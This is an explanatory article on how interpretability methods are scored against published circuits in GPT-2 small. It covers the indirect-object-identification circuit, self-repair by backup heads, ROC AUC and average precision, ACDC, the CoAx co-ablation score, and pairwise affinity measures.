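# Scoring whether recovered components belong to a known circuit in a neural network

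## What a known circuit is and what a membership score claims

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by how its internal parts work. Much of the field looks for circuits, which are small sets of parts that together produce one behaviour, such as picking the right name to end a sentence. Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so researchers have built methods that search automatically and return a ranking or grouping of the network's parts. This output is hard to check because nobody knows in advance which parts belong together. For a few behaviours in small networks, though, researchers have published a detailed circuit, so they can do a simple check of a new method by running it and measuring how well its output agrees with the published circuit.

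A membership score is a number that expresses how well the recovered components agree with a reference circuit. The reference circuit is the published circuit or, in artificial test cases, one that the experimenters planted. Its list of members supplies the labels, which serve as the right answers for scoring. The score takes little compute, but it is harder to say what a high score proves, because that depends on what the components are, how the reference circuit came about, and what the score counts.

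### Components, the residual stream and ablation

These networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer reads the stream, does a computation on it and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one number for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

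Two kinds of parts add to the stream: attention heads and neurons. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it gives a weight to that position and all earlier ones, collects information from them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream. A head "attends to" the positions with large weights. Neurons sit in the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which alternate with the attention layers and transform information within a single position. GPT-2 small, the model used in most of this literature, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 in all. Heads are usually named by layer and head number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

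Because everything is added into the residual stream, a researcher can remove one term of the sum and leave the rest. A component is any part that can be removed separately in this way: a head, a neuron or a group of neurons. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use a slightly broader definition that includes anything that adds its output to the stream, even a whole layer.

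Taking a component out is called ablation. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a collection of texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different text. Later layers may rely on a component's average output as a kind of constant, in which case setting it to zero disturbs more than intended. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy for this reason and used averages instead. Mean ablation erases whatever varies across the collection, such as which name a head is passing on. It keeps whatever stays the same, such as the fact that the head is passing on a name, so what it removes depends on which texts are in the collection.

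### The circuit for indirect object identification

The best-known reference circuit comes from the same work by Wang and colleagues. Their task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

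A person could solve the task by finding the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice, and saying the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that the model does roughly this, with 26 attention heads. They found the heads by working backwards from the output. At each stage, they replaced what a head sends along one direct path with what it sends there when the sentence contains other names, and measured how much the logit difference changed. They first found the heads that write the answer, then the heads that influence those, and so on back towards the start of the network. They grouped heads that seemed to do the same job into a head class.

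| Head class | Size | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the output of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
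| Name mover | 3 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until somebody ablates the name movers, then take over much of their work |

A circuit in this sense is a subset of the model's computation. Wang and colleagues run their circuit by ablating every head outside it, at every position. With those heads ablated, the circuit's 26 heads reach 87% of the full model's logit difference.

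Wang and colleagues give the circuit's size as 1.1% of all combinations of a head with a token position. Most scoring ignores positions and counts heads, and by that measure the circuit is 26 out of 144, or 18%. The circuit also contains no neurons. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers intact in all the main experiments, although ablating every MLP layer after the first makes the model prefer the wrong name. The circuit can therefore serve as an answer key for heads but not for neurons.

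### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers unexpectedly, when they ablated all three name movers. Those three heads write the answer, yet the logit difference fell by only 5% without them. Other heads, which had hardly affected the output before, were now raising the right name's logit. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report a similar result with zero ablation in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, where removing the name movers lowers a logit difference of about 2.5 by less than 0.3.

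This is self-repair: other components take over when one goes missing. A toy model that Gong and colleagues use in a proof shows why it is such a nuisance. Suppose a single term *w* in the logits carries the right answer, and the model outputs

logits = base + [*q* + (1 − *q*) · *a*] · *w*

where *q* is 1 if the name movers are present and 0 if they are not, and *a* is the same for one backup head. Remove the backup alone and the bracket is still 1. Remove the name movers alone and it is still 1, because now the backup supplies the whole term. Each ablation by itself has an effect of exactly zero, yet removing both wipes out the answer. Anybody who tests the parts one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

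Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair in real models is usually partial and varies widely from token to token. They compared a head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct token, with how far that logit falls when the head is ablated. If nothing compensated, ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. They ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text, and found self-repair in many of the later layers. Sometimes it more than made up for the missing head, and the model did better without it. Perhaps 30% of the self-repair needed no backup head and came from layer normalisation, which rescales the stream just before the logits. With one head gone the stream is often smaller, and the rescaling then amplifies whatever else points to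 the right token.

A small ablation effect has at least two possible explanations. The component may be irrelevant, or it may be important but have other heads that take over its function when it is ablated. The 26-head circuit includes both the important heads and their backups, and a method that relies on single ablations can miss either.

### ROC AUC

Most membership scores are a ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of members included against the share of non-members included as the cutoff moves down a method's ranking of components. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen member ranks above a randomly chosen non-member.

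Suppose a method ranks five heads, two of which are in the reference circuit, in this order from the top: member, non-member, member, non-member, non-member. There are 2 × 3 = 6 ways to pair a member with a non-member. The first member ranks above all three non-members and the second ranks above two, so 5 of the 6 pairs are in the right order and the ROC AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets 0.5 on average. Reversing the ranking in this example gives 1/6, which is worse than chance. A tied pair counts as half a correctly ordered pair.

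The calculation uses only the order of the heads, so a method that scores the members slightly above the non-members gets the same value as one that scores them far above.

### Three questions that look alike

"These heads belong together" can mean several things, and each has its own test.

A claim of membership can mean that each head individually belongs to the circuit. A node-level score tests this by ranking the components and checking whether the members rank above the rest. The score can cover only some of the circuit's members. For example, Gong and colleagues score how well a method finds the eight backup name movers when given the three name movers.

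Membership can mean that two heads belong to the same group. The method then has to give every pair of heads a number, called an affinity. The pair-level score, which Gong and colleagues call cluster-AUC, is the ROC AUC for using these affinities to tell pairs that share a group from pairs that do not. The score depends on how a group is defined. For example, heads 3.0 and 9.9 are both in the IOI circuit, but head 3.0 detects that "John" has occurred before, while head 9.9 copies "Mary" to the output six layers later. If the group is the circuit, this pair counts as a positive and should get a high affinity, but if the group is the head class, the pair counts as a negative and a high affinity is a mistake.

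Of the 325 pairs that the 26 heads make within the circuit, 277 are classified differently if the definition requires a shared class rather than a shared circuit. Only 48 pairs share a class, and 28 of those are pairs of backups. Papers also use the word "circuit" differently. Gong and colleagues describe their pair-level results as being about heads of the same circuit, but the circuits they list include the duplicate-token heads and the induction heads, which Wang and colleagues treat as classes inside one larger circuit.

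Finally, it can mean that the set as a whole produces the behaviour. Testing this requires ablating components and measuring the output, and the result can differ sharply from what membership suggests. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit with 13 of the reference circuit's 26 heads, leaving out the backups, the negative name movers and some of the duplicate-token and induction heads. On this one test, the smaller circuit did better when run by itself, coming within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, whereas the reference circuit missed by 0.46. Conversely, the eight backups all belong to the reference circuit, but nobody would expect them to solve the task without the heads that find the repeated name.

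### From a high score to "these form the circuit"

Suppose, then, that a new method gets a high ROC AUC against the IOI labels, and its developers conclude that the components it picked out form the IOI circuit. Between the number and the conclusion stand four premises:

1. The score reflects more than chance, or the imbalance between few members and many non-members.
2. The comparison set is fair. (The comparison set is the collection of components, or pairs, among which the members have to stand out.)
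3. The reference circuit is right.
4. Agreement with its labels implies the causal role that the labels stand for.

Chance is a bigger worry than one might think, because published circuits are small. Gong and colleagues look for eight backups among 141 candidate heads, the 144 minus the three name movers. To see what luck can do with so few, they shuffled the labels 10,000 times. The average ROC AUC was 0.50, as it should be, but one shuffle in twenty came out above 0.68. A method with a score of 0.65 on this task may have found nothing at all. Imbalance does its damage at the other end of the scale. Imagine a method that puts thirteen wrong heads at the very top and all eight backups straight after them. Every backup still beats 120 of the 133 non-members, so the ROC AUC is 0.90, and yet a researcher who inspects the ten best candidates will not find a single backup among them. (Average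 precision, a measure that weights the top of the list more heavily, exists for this problem.)

The table above shows how much the comparison set can affect a score. All eight backups are in layers 9, 10 and 11, the last three of the model. Ranking the 141 candidates by layer number, with later layers first and ties counted as half, gives a ROC AUC of 0.90 for finding the backups, without using any weights or activations. Among only the 33 candidates in those last three layers, the same ranking gets 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Most of the 141 candidates are in earlier layers, so including them raises the score of any signal that happens to grow with depth.

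The reference circuit is the output of a method that involves thresholds and judgement calls. Wang and colleagues write that they chose the eight backup heads "arbitrarily", taking heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2% once the name movers were removed. They add that the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. The choice may matter more for a score that has only eight positives. A head just below the 2% threshold counts as an error for any method that finds it, regardless of what the head does.

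People are most likely to use the last premise without noticing. The labels in the IOI circuit are causal claims, such as that one head moves the name and another blocks the subject, and Wang and colleagues based them largely on interventions. Matching the labels does not reproduce those interventions. Layer number agrees with the backup labels at 0.90, but being in a late layer is not what makes a head a backup. A more sophisticated signal can also track something that accompanies the causal role in this circuit but perhaps not in the next. Gong and colleagues accept that their own discovery method has to surface heads that behave like backups, not merely match labels, so they also ablate the heads that their ranking finds.

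## Scoring components one at a time

The simplest way to score a method is to treat circuit recovery as binary classification, where each component either belongs to the reference circuit or doesn't. Most methods give every component a number, and a researcher gets a circuit by keeping everything above some threshold. Lowering the threshold step by step traces out the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate (the share of members included) against the false positive rate (the share of non-members included). Both rates are needed because a method that returns the whole network has a perfect true positive rate.

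Researchers also score connections this way. A connection (or edge, since papers draw the network as a graph) is the route by which one component's output reaches a later component's input. Any head can read what any head in an earlier layer wrote to the residual stream, so there are far more connections than heads. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small and 1,041 in the IOI circuit. An answer key of connections is more detailed than one of heads, but members are much rarer. The circuit contains about 3% of the network's connections, compared with 18% of its heads (26 heads).

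### ACDC and its five circuits

Conmy and colleagues turned this into a standard evaluation. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output, testing each component's incoming connections one by one. To test a connection, it replaces the value passing along it with the value from a corrupted prompt, which is a similar text that doesn't call for the behaviour. If this increases the difference between the network's predictions and the full model's by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the connection permanently. A higher τ therefore leaves a smaller circuit.

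"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compared ACDC with two older methods adapted to the task. Subnetwork Probing learns a mask over the components, with a penalty for keeping too many. HISP (Head Importance Score for Pruning) uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters and keeps the top *k*.

The answer keys were five circuits from earlier work. Three came from language models: IOI, a "greater-than" circuit that completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and a circuit in a four-layer model that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The other two were tiny transformers that the Tracr compiler produced from short programs, one of which reverses a list.

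Each run of ACDC returns a set of connections rather than a ranking, so it gives a single point on the ROC plot, and a sweep over τ gives a scatter of points. Conmy and colleagues kept the best points and joined them pessimistically, with the curve as low as possible between neighbouring points. This can lower the area under the curve (AUC). For example, if a method has produced one circuit, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, the pessimistic curve has an area of 0.72, while straight lines through the same point give 0.85. A pessimistic AUC below 0.5 therefore needn't mean that the method does worse than chance.

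For the three language-model circuits, with the predictions compared by KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), the AUCs were:

| Circuit | What is scored | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Connections | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Components | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.668 |
| Greater-than | Connections | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-than | Components | 0.890 | 0.827 | 0.642 |
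| Docstring | Connections | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Docstring | Components | 0.950 | 0.928 | 0.881 |

ACDC scores highest in every row, but this result depends on the objective and the type of ablation. When the three methods optimise the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, ACDC's score for IOI connections drops from 0.869 to 0.589 and HISP scores highest, at 0.836. With the KL divergence and zero ablation, ACDC scores 0.539. The oddest case is the list-reversing transformer, where ACDC scored 0.200 with corrupted prompts but, on the same network with the same labels, recovered the circuit perfectly at every threshold with zero ablation.

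One cause appears in the IOI circuit, which includes negative name movers, heads that lower the correct name's logit. An algorithm that keeps only components that help the logit difference will discard these heads, and each one counts as a miss. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC missed them when it optimised the logit difference, and that even with the KL divergence it needed very small thresholds to find them. A low AUC here is partly due to the method selecting components by a different criterion from the one used to label them.

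### The practice in 2026

Later papers adopted the set-up. For example, *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used ROC AUC against the three language-model circuits to evaluate a faster method. Researchers still score against known circuits in 2026, but judging by three papers from that year, they now combine this with other tests and no longer agree on one version of the score.

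In *S³martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) judge a method mainly by how far a model's accuracy falls when they mask the nodes the method selects, and they don't use ROC AUC. As a second check, they report the percentage of the IOI circuit that each method recovers when it can keep 50, 100, 150 or 200 nodes. Their own method does about as well as activation patching, which ablates nodes one at a time, and better than most of the others. This percentage is a true positive rate at a fixed size, so false positives lower it only by taking up places within the size limit. That limit is generous, because the nodes include single neurons as well as heads and the IOI circuit has only 26 heads. A method that returned all 144 heads and no neurons would recover the whole circuit within the 150-node limit without distinguishing between heads.

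The other two papers do use ROC AUC, one for connections in networks with planted circuits and the other for the backup heads of the IOI circuit.

### How the sweep can reorder methods

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, work with small transformers that somebody has trained to carry out a known program with known components. This removes most of the doubt about the labels. They propose Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), which trains a neural network on such transformers together with their circuits and then applies it to new ones. They compare GCL with several other methods on 16 transformers that it had not seen:

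- ACDC and Subnetwork Probing, as above.
- EAP (edge attribution patching), which estimates from gradients what removing each connection would do.
- EAP-IG, which averages such gradients along a path between two inputs.
- PGExplainer, which they adapted from research on graph networks and which fits a new mask generator for every transformer.

The main comparison uses circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and joins the ten points with straight lines. EAP-IG has the highest median AUC, followed by PGExplainer with 0.950 and GCL with 0.946, while ACDC and EAP are slightly lower. When the comparison is repeated with every distinct score as a threshold, ACDC leads with 0.979, followed by EAP-IG with 0.975, EAP with 0.960 and GCL with 0.945. PGExplainer drops to 0.887.

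The spacing of the points matters because a coarse sweep hides how well a method orders the connections within each step. A straight line between two points on a ROC curve gives the same area as a tie between all the connections that enter between them. In a network with 1,000 connections, going from the 20% size to the 50% size adds 300 connections in one step. A method that puts the circuit's remaining members at the front of those 300 gets the same ten-point AUC as one that puts them at the back.

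The spacing is probably only part of the explanation. The two GCL results come from different configurations, because Tan and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the configuration again for the second evaluation. For some methods, a greedy search may have built the circuits at the ten sizes, so those circuits may not consist of the top-ranked components. For ACDC and Subnetwork Probing, "every threshold" means only the 16 settings in a sweep, each of which gives one point on the curve.

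The choice of sweep also affects conclusions about GCL itself. Its claimed advantage is that connections exchange information along the network's graph. When Tan and colleagues switch this exchange off, the median falls from 0.946 to 0.926 in the ten-point evaluation, and from 0.945 to 0.858 over all thresholds. The graph looks like a minor refinement in the ten-point results, but the all-threshold results suggest that the method depends on it. Tan and colleagues treat the ten-point version as primary because it evaluates every method on circuits of the same sizes. That is a fair reason, but a 0.02 lead for one method over another means little if the order changes with the sweep.

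### CoAx: a score for heads that wake up

Gong and colleagues also score single components, but they target the members that are hardest to find, the eight backup name movers. Their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), requires a researcher to specify which heads might fail, in this case the three name movers. It then searches for heads that become more important once those are removed.

It ablates each of the other 141 heads twice. Write *z* for the logits that the model produces at the end of the sentence, with a subscript for what has been ablated: *z*₀ for the intact model, *z*ᵤ for the model without candidate *u*, *z*_S for the model without the name movers, and *z*_S+u for the model without either. The effect of the candidate is *z*₀ − *z*ᵤ while the name movers are present, and *z*_S − *z*_S+u after they have gone. The CoAx score is the growth in the size of this effect:

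score(*u*) = *E*(*z*_S − *z*_S+u) − *E*(*z*₀ − *z*ᵤ)

The function *E* turns a change *v* in some 50,000 logits into a single number:

*E*(*v*) = average over prompts of Σᵢ *p*ᵢ (*v*ᵢ − *v̄*)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives to token *i*, and *v̄* is the average change, weighted by those probabilities. So *E* is the variance of the logit change, with likely tokens counting for more. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's predictions as they were, and *E* is then zero. If an ablation lowers only the logit of "Mary" by 1, and the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8, *E* is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. CoAx never needs to know that "Mary" is the right answer. (The particular choice of *E* helps a little. With a plain sum of squares in its place, the AUC that CoAx reaches falls from 0.941 to 0.905.)

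A head scores high if it had no effect before and has a large one now, and it scores zero if it matters equally in both conditions, however important it is. Besides the intact pass, the procedure takes 283 passes over the prompts, which run in seconds on GPT-2 small.

### Why the intact model may not be enough

It would be simpler to leave the name movers alone and look for the backups in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a large class of such scores can fail, with the toy model from the discussion of self-repair:

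logits = base + [*q* + (1 − *q*) · *a*] · *w*

As before, *q* is 1 with the name movers and 0 without them, and *a* belongs to the backup head. Now add an irrelevant head whose activation is also 1 but which appears nowhere in the formula, and compare the two heads while *q* is 1:

- Their activations are the same, since both are 1.
- Ablating either one changes nothing. For the backup, this is the zero effect from before.
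- Nudging either activation changes nothing. The derivative of the logits with respect to *a* is (1 − *q*) · *w*, which is zero while *q* is 1.

The backup head and the irrelevant head have the same activation, derivative and ablation effect, so any score that depends only on these three quantities must give both heads the same value. Removing the name movers sets *q* to 0. Ablating the backup head then removes *w* from the logits, while ablating the irrelevant head still has no effect. The CoAx score is *E*(*w*), which is above zero, for the backup head and zero for the irrelevant head.

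The proof covers only perfectly dormant heads and scores based on those three quantities. Real backups have a small effect even in the intact model, and the intact model contains other information that can help identify them. Gong and colleagues rank heads by how closely the strength of their output tracks that of the name movers across prompts, which requires no ablation, and get an AUC of 0.93 for the backups. Ranking heads by how much they attend from the end of the sentence to the right name gives 0.96, but thinking of that score requires knowing what a name mover does. The intact model therefore does contain evidence of the backups, but the proof rules out finding every possible backup by measuring how much each head matters on its own.

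### How well CoAx recovers the backups

The main result is an AUC of 0.941 for CoAx, against 0.665 for AtP*, the best score that estimates importance in the intact model. AtP* is a refined form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of an ablation without running it. AtP* corrects for some of the ways self-repair distorts those gradients.

But this comparison gives CoAx an advantage, since it knows which heads are the name movers and AtP* doesn't. Gong and colleagues also ran fairer comparisons. They measured each head's effect in three ways, and scored each measure in the intact model, in the model without name movers, and as the difference between the two:

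| Measure of a head's effect | Intact model | Name movers removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 (CoAx) |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP* | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Removing the name movers helps every measure, and the subtraction helps more. Without it, heads that were important all along crowd the top of the list. AtP* does almost as well as CoAx once it gets the same treatment, so the credit should go to the comparison between the two conditions and much less to the way CoAx measures an effect. (CoAx still has the advantage that it doesn't need to know the right answer.)

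These figures are for zero ablation, and they also depend on the type of ablation. With mean ablation, the score for ranking by single ablations in the intact model rises from 0.603 to 0.753, well above the supposed best of 0.665, and CoAx rises to 0.974. The gap is still large, at about 0.22 instead of 0.28.

CoAx's score of 0.941 varies by only 0.004 between four sets of prompts, but this is weak evidence that the score is precise, because it is based on only eight positives. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling, gives a 95% interval of 0.885 to 0.986 for CoAx and 0.471 to 0.828 for AtP*. The intervals don't overlap, and the AtP* interval includes the score expected by chance.

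The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues labelled these heads as backups based on what they did after the name movers were ablated, and CoAx measures nearly the same thing. Ranking heads by the change in their direct effect on the two names' logits is even closer to how the labels were made, and it beats CoAx with 0.971. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second set of labels without ablating any name movers. They took heads that attend to the right name and copy it, and set aside the strongest contributors, which were exactly the three name movers. They also excluded heads that came close to those three, which left five weak contributors as presumed backups. Three of the five are among the original eight. CoAx identifies these five with an AUC of 0.983, while ranking by single ablations in the intact model gets 0.444. Five is a very small number of positives, but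 the result makes it less likely that the original 0.941 only reflects how the labels were made.

### Why half of the top eight can be wrong

Although the AUC is 0.941, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads are backups. The top ten contain the same four, the top fifteen contain five, and the top twenty contain six.

Eight backups and 133 other heads make 1,064 pairs, so an AUC of 0.941 means that about 63 pairs are in the wrong order. On average, each backup has about eight of the other heads ranked above it. The AUC stays high because eight is a small share of 133. But a researcher looking for eight backups would like to stop after reading eight heads, and eight wrong ones are enough to fill that list. Having more non-members reduces the effect of each mistake on ROC AUC, but each non-member ranked above a backup still gives the researcher one more head to check.

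Average precision measures what such a reader cares about. Precision is the share of the selected heads that are members. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each member's rank, counting every head down to that rank as selected. The imaginary method from earlier put thirteen wrong heads first and all eight backups straight after them. Its precision is 1/14 at the first backup, 2/15 at the second, and so on up to 8/21 at the eighth. Its average precision is 0.24, although its ROC AUC is 0.90.

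CoAx has an average precision of 0.557, and AtP* has 0.098. Chance is 0.5 for ROC AUC, but the expected average precision for a random order of 141 heads with eight members is about 0.09. AtP* is therefore barely better than chance and has no backups in its top eight, though its ROC AUC of 0.665 made it look better. CoAx is about six times better than chance, but still gets half of its top eight wrong.

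Subtracting the two values may be part of the trouble. If *E* grows from 1.0 to 1.2 for one head and from 0.01 to 0.11 for another, the first gets the higher score, although the second has grown elevenfold and looks much more like a backup. Gong and colleagues tried dividing the values instead. The AUC rose to 0.984, the top eight contained 5.75 backups on average, and all eight backups were in the top twenty. They keep the difference as the default, partly because a ratio becomes unstable when a head's effect in the intact model is close to zero. The published list may also be incomplete, with some of the "wrong" heads actually taking over part of the name movers' work.

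Connections show the same pattern. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, the median circuit contains 5.7% of the network's connections. GCL has an AUC of 0.946, but when it may select at most as many connections as the true circuit has, its median precision is 0.534 and it finds 46% of the circuit. ACDC has a slightly lower AUC in that evaluation, but under the same limit its precision is 0.708 and it finds 56%. Choosing between the two by AUC would therefore select the worse method for finding a circuit of about the right size.

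### Removing the wrong heads

A sceptic could object that any serious damage to the model makes the same late heads more important, so CoAx doesn't detect backups of the name movers in particular. If so, it shouldn't matter much which three heads one removes first.

Gong and colleagues tested this with deliberately wrong sets of heads. They drew 5,000 random sets of three and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth in the network, how much their removal lowers the logit difference, and how far it moves the output as measured by *E*. They then ran CoAx on new prompts with each wrong set in place of the name movers, and scored the result against the same eight backups. The average AUC was about 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.13 across the wrong sets. With the real name movers, it was 0.944 on one set of new prompts and 0.934 on another.

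This is strong evidence against the sceptic. The matched sets disturb the output about as much and at about the same depth, but the backups don't rise in the ranking. Layer normalisation doesn't explain the result either, although it accounts for some of the self-repair in real models. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling fixed at the intact model's values, the AUC rose to 0.983, because heads that aren't backups no longer appeared to grow.

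Other parts of the IOI circuit don't work as substitutes for the name movers. Removing the S-inhibition heads first gives an AUC of 0.688, and removing the induction heads first gives 0.359. Adding heads from outside the circuit to the name movers also lowers the AUC, to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four. CoAx is therefore hard to use on a new circuit, where researchers can't yet be sure which heads contribute most. If they supply a roughly correct set, the ranking looks as orderly as the one that scored 0.941, and without labels they can't compute an AUC to see that it is worse.

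## Scoring pairs of components

Node-level scores don't measure whether a method separates a circuit's components by role. The IOI circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and a method that ranked all 26 at the top would score a perfect 1 even if it didn't distinguish induction heads from name movers. To check a claimed grouping, researchers score pairs of components. A method does well if it links two induction heads more strongly than it links an induction head to a name mover.

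### From a table of affinities to one number

The pair-level score is a ROC AUC over pairs of components. A method's affinities form a square matrix with a row and a column for each component, and *n* components make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different pairs. A pair is positive if both components belong to the same group in the reference circuit, and the negatives come from the other pairs.

Take six heads, of which A, B and C form a class and D, E and F are outside it. Suppose a method returns these affinities:

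| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B | | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C | | | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| D | | | | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| E | | | | | 0.65 |

The positive pairs are AB, AC and BC. Nine pairs have one member in the class and one outside it. If only those nine count as negatives, there are 3 × 9 = 27 comparisons between a positive pair and a negative pair. One comparison is wrong because CD (0.55) ranks above BC (0.50), so the score is 26/27, or about 0.96.

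In the pairs DE, DF and EF, both components are outside the class. If these pairs also count as negatives, there are 36 comparisons. Each of the three ranks above both AC and BC, which adds six mistakes and lowers the score to 29/36, or 0.81. But D, E and F may form their own class. If every pair that shares a class counts as positive, there are six positives and nine negatives, with one mistake in 54 comparisons, so the score is 0.98.

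All three scores come from the same affinities, so a pair-level score means little without a definition of the negatives. The problem is larger in the IOI circuit. Among its 26 heads, the three name movers make 3 positive pairs, 69 pairs have one member in the class, and 253 pairs are wholly outside it. In 45 of those 253 pairs, both heads belong to the same one of the other six classes. Counting every pair except the 3 positives as negative would penalise a method for finding those classes.

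### Affinities from ablation and activity

Gong and colleagues compared four affinities on the IOI head classes in the first version of their paper, from July 2026. The simplest is the similarity of single-ablation effects. Ablate one head and record the change *x* in the logits, then restore it, ablate the other head and record the change *y*. If the two heads do the same job, *x* and *y* should look alike. The measure *E* that CoAx uses is a variance weighted by the intact model's probabilities, and the matching way to compare two changes is the weighted covariance:

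Σᵢ *p*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)

This is positive if both ablations raise and lower the same likely tokens, and negative if they push those tokens in opposite directions. By this measure, name movers and negative name movers are opposites. The approach works poorly under self-repair, when other heads make up for each ablation, because *x* and *y* are then small and mostly reflect side effects.

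Synergy avoids part of this problem by also ablating the two heads together. It is the size of whatever remains of the joint effect after subtracting the two single effects. For heads *u* and *t*, with *z* for the logits as before:

(*z*₀ − *z*ᵤₜ) − (*z*₀ − *z*ᵤ) − (*z*₀ − *z*ₜ) = *z*ᵤ + *z*ₜ − *z*₀ − *z*ᵤₜ

Suppose that ablating either head alone lowers the logit of "Mary" by 0.1, and ablating both lowers it by 1.5. The single effects add up to only 0.2, leaving 1.3 unexplained, because each head compensates when the other is ablated. In the toy model of self-repair, which is the extreme case, both single effects are zero and the joint effect is the whole term *w*. On the real circuit, Gong and colleagues found that ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

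The remainder can also be negative. If one head only passes on what the other produces, ablating either head or both might lower the logit by 1. The single effects add up to 2, so the remainder is 1 − 2 = −1. Synergy measures the size of the remainder, not its sign, so it is high both for heads that replace each other and for heads that depend on each other.

Scoring every pair also takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small's 144 heads make 10,296 pairs, and each pair requires its own joint ablation, while CoAx takes 283 passes.

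Co-activation is the correlation between the strengths of two heads' outputs across many prompts. It is measured on the intact model, so it needs no ablation. Gong and colleagues averaged the absolute values of such correlations when they ranked single heads against the name movers, but for one pair the natural score is the correlation itself. Heads that are active on the same prompts get a high affinity even if they write unrelated things.

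### Affinities from the weights

The fourth affinity is the projection kernel, which needs no prompts. An attention head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine where it attends, the value matrix determines what it collects there, and the output matrix writes the result into the residual stream. In GPT-2 small the stream has 768 dimensions, but each matrix reads from or writes to only a 64-dimensional subspace of it. If the subspace that one head writes to overlaps with the subspace that a later head's query matrix reads from, the first head can influence where the second one attends.

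The projection kernel measures the overlap with principal angles. Pick one direction in each subspace so that the angle between the two is as small as possible. Then do the same again using only directions at right angles to those already picked, and continue until there are 64 angles. The kernel is

PK = cos²*θ*₁ + cos²*θ*₂ + … + cos²*θ*₆₄

A shared direction adds 1 to the sum and a perpendicular one adds 0, so the kernel runs from 0 to 64. For example, two planes in three-dimensional space that cross at 60 degrees share one line, which adds 1. Their remaining directions add cos² 60° = 0.25, so the kernel is 1.25 out of a possible 2. Unrelated subspaces usually score above zero. A random 64-dimensional subspace captures on average 64/768 of any direction's squared length, so the kernel averages about 5.3 for two random subspaces of this size.

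The older way of comparing heads by their weights is the Composition Score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021:

CS = ‖*W′W*‖ / (‖*W′*‖ ‖*W*‖)

Here *W* is the product of the earlier head's output and value matrices. When the score measures the earlier head's influence on where the later head attends, *W′* is the product of the later head's query and key matrices. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high if *W′* reads strongly from the directions in which *W* writes strongly.

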